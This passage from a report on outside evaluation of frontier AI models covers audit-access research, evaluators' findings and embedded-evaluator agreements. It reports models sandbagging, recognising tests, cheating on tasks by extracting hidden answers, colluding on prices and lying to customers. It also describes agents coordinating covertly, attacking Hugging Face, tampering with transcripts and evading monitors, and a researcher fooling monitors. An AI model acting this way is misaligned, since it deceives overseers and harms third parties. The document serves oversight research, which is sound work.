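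An auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box tool, so the extra access can't reduce what the auditor can find. The agent did worse with it because it spent its limited effort on confusing results. For example, one white-box tool, meant to make the models more honest, often made them report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

The results also depend on what counts as black-box access. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) found that the most effective way to get at a model's secret was to write the start of its reply and let it finish. White-box techniques also helped consistently, but less. Cywiński and colleagues call writing the start of the reply a black-box technique because the auditor sees only text, but such methods can need controls that are not standard, such as having the model write the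 user's turn. A developer that offers auditors only an ordinary chat window would withhold some of the best black-box tools.

Zhong and colleagues asked whether white-box tools matter more when the model can't be trusted to explain itself. They trained 720 small models to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car given its age and colour, by following a hidden rule. Some models learned to explain the rule correctly, some to give no explanation, and some to describe a false rule with confidence. The auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

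When the model's explanations were true, asking for one worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. White-box access therefore helps most when the auditor has reason to doubt the model's explanations, but the gain was small even in a simple setting.

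A model may also hide its abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team at the UK AI Security Institute five models, two of them trained to underperform. After 160 hours, the team had classified only one model correctly and wrongly suspected all three harmless ones. The team had a white-box tool that would have led to somewhat better answers, but didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

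The team then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, which raised its score to two out of five. Retraining a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration restored its full performance, but the same method sometimes improved harmless models too. The team also ran out of time before retraining one of the five models. The main game had only one team and five models, too few to estimate a general detection rate, but the result suggests that an evaluator with deep access also needs enough time and well-tested tools to use it.

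### From planted flaws to real ones

Researchers plant flaws so that they know the right answer, but planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this by studying odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when asked to explain some code. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", apparently caused the error, since it appeared in only one of 30 replies when the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

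Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The agent could read the conversation and, in some tests, use one of three white-box tools that had helped auditors find planted behaviours. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for agents built on three companies' models.

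They suggest a reason for the difference. A planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word, so it stands out. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. The tools typically picked up both the cause and the behaviour but almost never indicated that one led to the other.

This is strong evidence against assuming that success with planted flaws will carry over to real audits. It is weaker evidence that white-box access is useless, because anyone who can query the model could answer these questions by changing the prompt and checking the result. The test therefore leaves out the problems for which auditors most need to see the model's internals. The agent was also allowed only to read activations, not to change them or retrain the model.

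The experiments by Goyal and colleagues have limitations. To train a probe for fairness gaps, they needed more than a thousand similar models with known gaps, and an auditor of a new frontier model has no comparable set of models. Their charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, chosen by their scores on the test data. If the runs' scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best would be about 0.023 above the average, more than some of the differences between levels of access.

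If a probe detects lies well with one hidden layer, that much access is enough for that task, at least on those models. But when a probe gains nothing from more access, a better method might still have gained something, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. The score of 0.50 for substituted answers is a firmer negative result than most, because the prediction in that case gives the auditor no useful information unless the auditor can learn how that particular model behaves.

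Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules for audits specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, rather than access alone. They also suggest that an auditor who is refused access to a model's internals could negotiate for more data or computing power instead. That seems sensible for measuring something like a fairness gap. For lie detection, however, the amount of extra data or computing power needed to make up for less access varied so much between four models that a regulator couldn't safely apply one figure to another model.

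The bargain also leaves the auditor dependent on the developer. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer decides how many queries the auditor may send. The auditor can buy its own computing power, but of the resources in these experiments, computing power helped least with detecting lies and substituted answers.

Goyal and colleagues varied only what the auditor could see of a model. They mention documentation and logs as resources that others could test the same way.

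## What outside evaluators of frontier AI models were given and could conclude

Evaluators who work with a developer can get documents, logs and interviews as well as a model. Some have published what they received and what they could not establish. Many of these accounts come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR takes no payment from developers for this work but accepts free access to their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports since March 2023 on the abilities of particular models. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone can download.

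### Claude Opus 4.6

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it let several outside groups test the model. Anthropic included their conclusions in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. Two of the groups looked for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of the model over three working days. It checked whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if used inside an AI company, and found no instances. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but declined to give a formal assessment.

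Apollo's reason was that the model often wrote that it might be in a test. A model that suspects this may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial new experiments that would have taken a long time to develop. It agreed with Anthropic on a summary stating that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

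Extra time would have helped Apollo only if it had used that time to build different tests. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* is therefore only partly right to attribute Apollo's decision to a lack of time.

The institute and Apollo had similar results but treated them differently. The institute reported that it had found no sabotage but listed limits to that finding, such as that the model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. The institute also measured how well the model recognised tests. Given one simulated conversation and one real one, Opus 4.6 identified the simulation 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of the institute's interactions, compared with about 11% for the older models. Apollo saw such remarks often, so their frequency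 probably depends a lot on the test.

A clean result is weaker evidence that a model is aligned if a misaligned model would often get one too. Suppose an evaluator initially puts the chance that a model is misaligned at 10%, and expects any well-behaved model to pass. A pass lowers that estimate to about 1% if a misaligned model would pass one time in ten, but only to about 9% if it would pass nine times in ten because it recognises tests. The institute's finding holds for its own tests, but Apollo was right that such results are weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

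Anthropic's own researchers could run further tests because they were able to change the model's activations, and they suppressed several internal signals associated with being in a test. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero. An outside evaluator would need white-box access to repeat this experiment.

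Evidence of misconduct is easier to get from ordinary access. Another outside group, Andon Labs, had the model run a simulated vending-machine business, mainly to measure its abilities. It reported that the model colluded on prices and lied to customers about refunds. A transcript is enough to show that the model did this in the simulation, although its instructions were to do what it took to maximise profit. In this case the evaluator held the evidence, and it briefly shared transcripts with Anthropic on condition that they be used only to diagnose the behaviour.

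METR reviewed Anthropic's written argument that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was low. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the risk report and other material. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report generally represented its evidence clearly, and described what Anthropic had removed from the public version. Such a review can find gaps in a developer's reasoning even when new tests would reveal little, but it relies heavily on evidence the developer collected.

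### GPT-5.6 Sol

For an evaluation published in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. OpenAI supplied instructions for setting up the model as a coding agent and updated its answers to an earlier questionnaire about risk.

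METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

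| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. In November 2025, it had estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom. For Sol, the top is eight times the bottom under the standard method and almost 900 times if METR leaves out the cheating.

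More access to Sol would probably not have fixed this. METR could already read the model's reasoning and see many of its attempts to cheat, but when a model cheats on a 20-hour task, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. METR needed long tasks that were harder to cheat on, or perhaps different instructions, since it believes the wording of a task affects how often models cheat.

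METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Where its own tests failed, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR found this reassuring, because a company that catches and reports overt misconduct would probably catch more serious misconduct too. But this reasoning applies only to incidents that OpenAI had noticed. When METR published its evaluation on 26 June, OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. According to The Indian Express, they hacked through several systems over two months without anyone realising. METR had warned that a pre-release evaluation could not establish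 whether models were learning to evade monitoring, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried a broader assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the companies' internal use of AI over a four-week window, rather than one model before its release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

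The report deals with "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that the agents could not have made these deployments highly robust against efforts to find and stop them.

The second conclusion also depends on the companies' defences, so tests of the models alone could not have supported it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes some of the private evidence. Information about the models' design showed that they could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so monitoring what they wrote was likely to work. The companies also said that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR had to take that largely on trust, as an auditor does with a representation letter.

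METR had stronger evidence about Anthropic's monitoring because one of its researchers spent several weeks inside the company trying to defeat it. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat, because these models do most of their planning in writing.

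METR says this breadth and depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. It wrote this in an update for its supporters, so it had a reason to present the project favourably. The explanation is still plausible, because an evaluator can't judge whether a company would catch a rogue agent without knowing how the company looks for one.

The developers decided which of their private information METR could publish, but they had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments. METR had less freedom with its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve. METR had an informal understanding that the June review would cover only confidentiality, and the review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any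 conclusion that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the June evaluation as robust formal oversight.

One weakness of the Frontier Risk Report was that any developer that had not yet approved the release of its private information could leave the pilot without METR announcing it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth developer took part and left, so a company's silence is as ambiguous here as in Dye's model.

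METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that developers had removed other interesting supporting details, which it did not flag. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Readers can use the report to judge the general level of risk at the four developers, but not which was safest.

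### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents began to coordinate through an unauthorised message board during a hacking test in which they should have had no contact with one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate at its offices. They planned to stay for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They could read the agents' logs only on site.

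METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions that the researchers agreed with OpenAI in advance:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the hacking test itself contribute to their behaviour?

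OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's response was adequate.

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was that day, and the records METR saw support this. But agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems afterwards. According to The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said this later activity was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. Readers therefore can't use METR's answers to judge the whole incident, though the narrow scope doesn't make those answers wrong.

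#### Checking the records

On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this selection left gaps, so for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board. Some of these were also in the first set. In all, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

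The extra records changed the evaluators' understanding. For example, they had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project, but on the third visit they learned that it usually meant a particular agent, which had organised much of the work.

METR then used the message board to check whether the transcripts were complete. The researchers took a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts were missing small parts, so the dataset contained only a little over 90% of that activity.

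This works like a financial auditor's search for unrecorded debts. A sample of 100 gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points for a share near 95%, which is precise enough here. But OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts, and agents had also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same software system. METR found this estimate consistent with what it knew but did not check it carefully.

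The agents had also tampered with about 7% of the transcripts to make it look as if they had run a different command. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to see. By the time OpenAI copied the message board, agents had also gained administrator rights on the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the board much but could not rule it out. OpenAI said it had not redacted the transcripts, but it might not have known what its agents had changed.

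#### The missing model

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had set out in July what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need. The inquiry met only part of that standard.

| What METR recommended | What the researchers had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
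| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | No search, because training was outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it prevented METR from rerunning the model under different conditions. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and METR concluded that this had led them to look for ways to cheat. The best test of that conclusion would have been to give the same model only solvable tasks and see whether it still cheated.

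#### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, which also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

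These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, one of those agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

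The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR saw no sign that the readers had lied but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records.

METR's counts and its account of the main events are probably more reliable than its descriptions of individual agents' motives. The researchers could test many of the counts against a second dataset, but they often had to accept an AI reader's summary of why an agent acted as it did. They could not have examined most of the material in six days without AI readers.

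#### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

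METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting decisions. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims.

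### Time and publication terms

Developers have given evaluators anywhere from days to months. The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, far fewer than the 20 in the European Union's code of practice. Some later projects lasted much longer, but they examined how a company worked instead of testing a model before release.

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could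 not independently disclose what it had redacted.

In another evaluation, from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had staff interviews, benchmark scores for unreleased models and detailed figures on training. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

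| Evaluation in 2026 | Time | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Four-week window | Could withhold private facts and leave silently, but not approve the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Had to approve the post |
| Hugging Face inquiry | Six days on site | Could redact private facts, and METR could say whether this mattered |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Three weeks | Could redact the summary, and evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
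| Anthropic's research speed | Eleven weeks | Could redact private facts, and METR could say whether this mattered |

Evaluators with deeper access were not always freer to publish. The two evaluators of OpenAI's monitoring saw its internal code but could publish less about their work than METR could about the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes an existing contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that in October 2026 Anthropic announced broader rights for METR, including the right to question redactions publicly.

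In the study of Anthropic's research speed, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, according to a German version of its summary in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. That judgement was uncertain, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reported that METR's staff disagreed on some points.

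Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. This is a good reason to withhold details of training methods. But Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need in order to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

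An evaluator with deep access can therefore rely less on the developer, but the public must still rely on the evaluator. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without any trade secrets becoming public.

### What evaluators' accounts of their own limits can prove

Most of what is known about these constraints comes from the evaluators themselves. Some of their admissions are credible because they are embarrassing, such as METR's report that its AI readers had invented differences between datasets. But METR wants developers to give evaluators more access, so it has a reason to emphasise what it lacked. It also has a reason to understate this, because it wants to stay on good terms with those developers.

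METR has criticised a developer despite their good relations. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research and found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the small sample and the wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. The review shows that METR is willing to publish an unfavourable judgement, but it does not show how often METR has softened or dropped one.

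Evidence that an evaluator says it lacked would not necessarily have changed its conclusion. The Hugging Face inquiry comes closest to showing that missing evidence had such an effect, because the researchers wrote versions of their report before they got the full set of transcripts. Ajeya Cotra of METR said their view of the incident changed in big ways over the six days, according to The Indian Express. But each return visit gave them more time and faster processing as well as new data, so it's hard to know which of these changed their view. If METR published the earlier versions, readers could at least see which of the seven answers had changed.

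Evaluators can also describe only the limits they know about. METR could estimate how much agent activity was missing from the transcripts because it had the message board to compare them with. It had no similar way to count its AI readers' undetected mistakes. In June, it could not have listed the unauthorised message boards among the incidents OpenAI had failed to report, because it didn't know the boards existed.

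An evaluation that reports many limitations is not necessarily worse than one that reports few. METR spent several pages on the weaknesses of the Hugging Face inquiry, partly because it had enough access to find them. The UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6 and reported one paragraph of limitations. If a regulator ranked evaluations higher for reporting fewer limitations, evaluators would have a reason to look for fewer.

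## Agreements that place evaluators inside AI companies

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI's offices and a fixed list of questions. An embedded evaluator stays longer, works on the developer's own systems and, in the most ambitious version, can see about as much as an employee. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed evaluators in September 2026, but their agreements differed greatly. By December, one of OpenAI's evaluators was complaining publicly about its access.

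### The September pledges

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check that each developer kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models were aligned. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access.

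A White House agreement signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also calls for independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. In a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and describes its own commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls. Under that wording, a company could probably meet the accord with an outside review of its safeguards that gave reviewers far less access than an employee has.

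### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic's announcement of 18 September 2026, promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They would watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, and talk to staff directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the arrangement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

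According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. METR may examine the company's incidents and safety practices as well as its models, and may publish its findings without prior approval. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

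UA.News describes three tiers of outside evaluation at Anthropic:

- At the lowest, evaluators such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- In the middle, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval.
- At the top, evaluators get access close to an employee's.

METR was the only evaluator in the top tier in October, so Accenture had apparently not yet received everything Anthropic promised it in September. The tiers also give evaluators with deeper access more freedom to publish.

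Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic, because banks get whole teams with rotating staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. AI agents can do much of the reading, but METR's experience in the Hugging Face inquiry showed that they make mistakes people don't notice. A bank also can't remove its inspectors, who answer to a regulator, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

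### OpenAI's evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Thezvi's blog commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length.

Apollo has the broadest task of the four. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. It will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment, that of its successors, or the mechanisms that keep it under control. OpenAI put the task as four claims for Apollo to assess, in two stages:

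1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion when staff used them inside the company.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. METR can decide what to search for within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second study of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on the study's scope.

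Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they leave out. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting what happens inside models, will help analyse training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, so its work is closer to consulting than auditing.

None of these four studies is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Thezvi points this out and adds that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce stated at the start that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord, which it has plausibly met, but not Altman's pledge. These agreements don't yet meet that pledge, though OpenAI calls them a first phase, so later ones may.

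### The terms side by side

The first table compares what the evaluators can examine.

| Agreement | Scope | Duration | Systems and documents | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Models, alignment and safeguards | Investment planned over five years | Comparable to an employee's | Can speak to employees directly |
| Anthropic and METR | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Not stated | Similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
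| OpenAI and Apollo | Four claims about subversion | Four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Authorised employees whom OpenAI selects |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Not stated | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Relevant researchers and engineers |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests, their results and safety documents | Researchers who can explain the context |
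| OpenAI and Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Works with OpenAI's researchers |

The second covers what they can tell the public and who pays.

| Agreement | What the developer may redact | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Not stated | May report incidents, but no reporting standards exist yet | Anthropic pays |
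| Anthropic and METR | Customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | No approval needed | METR's own funds |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Two reports | Not stated |
| OpenAI and METR | Not stated | May publish findings | METR takes no money from AI companies |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Not stated | Nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use | Not stated |
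| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not stated | Will publish some findings | Not stated |

### How a clause changes a conclusion

Apollo's agreement is the easiest to study, because Apollo has published many of its terms. Apollo may discuss confidential subjects only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects these employees, although Apollo can suggest names.

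Suppose 200 people worked on a model and 10 of them saw it tamper with a monitor. If Apollo interviewed 15 people at random, it would have about a 55% chance of reaching at least one of the 10. If OpenAI chose the 15 from among the other 190, the chance would be zero. This could happen without a bad motive, since a company asked for knowledgeable staff will naturally offer team leaders, who may not have seen the incident. The right to suggest names helps only if Apollo can find out who was there. Records of who intervened in a training run could help with this, and OpenAI has agreed to provide intervention records.

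Under another clause, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in these conversations unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team restarted a training run after the model disabled a safety check. Apollo can report the restart if it finds it in the logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to it.

This rule makes some sense, because a single employee may misremember or may have heard something second-hand. But OpenAI has more reason to attest to reassuring statements than damaging ones, so the statements that reach the public will probably be more favourable than those Apollo heard.

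Apollo has some protection if OpenAI declines to attest, because it can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers can then apply the scepticism in Milgrom's model, knowing that OpenAI has held something back. The clause would be much worse if Apollo had to keep the refusal secret.

Redactions can also mislead readers if the evaluator isn't allowed to disclose them. Suppose an evaluator has 20 pieces of evidence, 15 reassuring and 5 worrying, and the developer redacts four of the worrying ones. Readers then see 15 reassuring items and one worrying one. An evaluator that can disclose the redactions can tell readers that four items are missing and whether they matter. METR has the right to do this at Anthropic, and Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research did not have it in their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, though they told The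 Straits Times that they expected more transparency in future.

The agreements also differ in the grounds they allow for redaction. Anthropic may only ask METR to remove certain categories of information, and METR can check whether a passage contains, for example, customer data. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove any confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential, so an outsider would find it hard to prove that OpenAI asked for a removal for that reason.

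Even a short list of categories that a company may redact can cover important evidence. METR's Frontier Risk Report relied partly on private information about model design. If Anthropic redacted a similar detail under the category of model architecture, METR could still state its conclusion, but readers could not check the reason for it.

OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo itself if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. This limits what Apollo can conclude as well as what evidence the public can see. Apollo and OpenAI have agreed that Apollo's reports will list the questions it couldn't assess, much as a financial auditor explains a scope limitation.

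The length of an agreement affects whether an evaluator can check that the problems it finds have been fixed. In the summer review, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. An evaluator with continuing access could test each fix by trying to exploit the flaw again.

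### Why companies limit access

AI developers worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times. Some evaluators work for several developers at once. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could learn about unreleased work at two competitors.

An evaluator that holds a developer's secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Attackers can steal less from an evaluator whose staff use the developer's laptops and leave confidential files on the developer's systems.

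Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. OpenAI says it developed its procedures with the evaluators' input, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It says it published them partly to advance discussion of what the norms should be.

Critics accept that some information needs protection but object to how much the developer gets to decide. Apollo itself holds that a truly independent assessment requires the same access as an employee, including any data, logs and documents the developer would prefer to hide. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation. If a model did well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, an evaluator would need the training data to tell whether the developer had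 trained it to pass that test.

Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, said that in his last week there he saw outside evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised access like an employee's. He and two other dismissed colleagues believe that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

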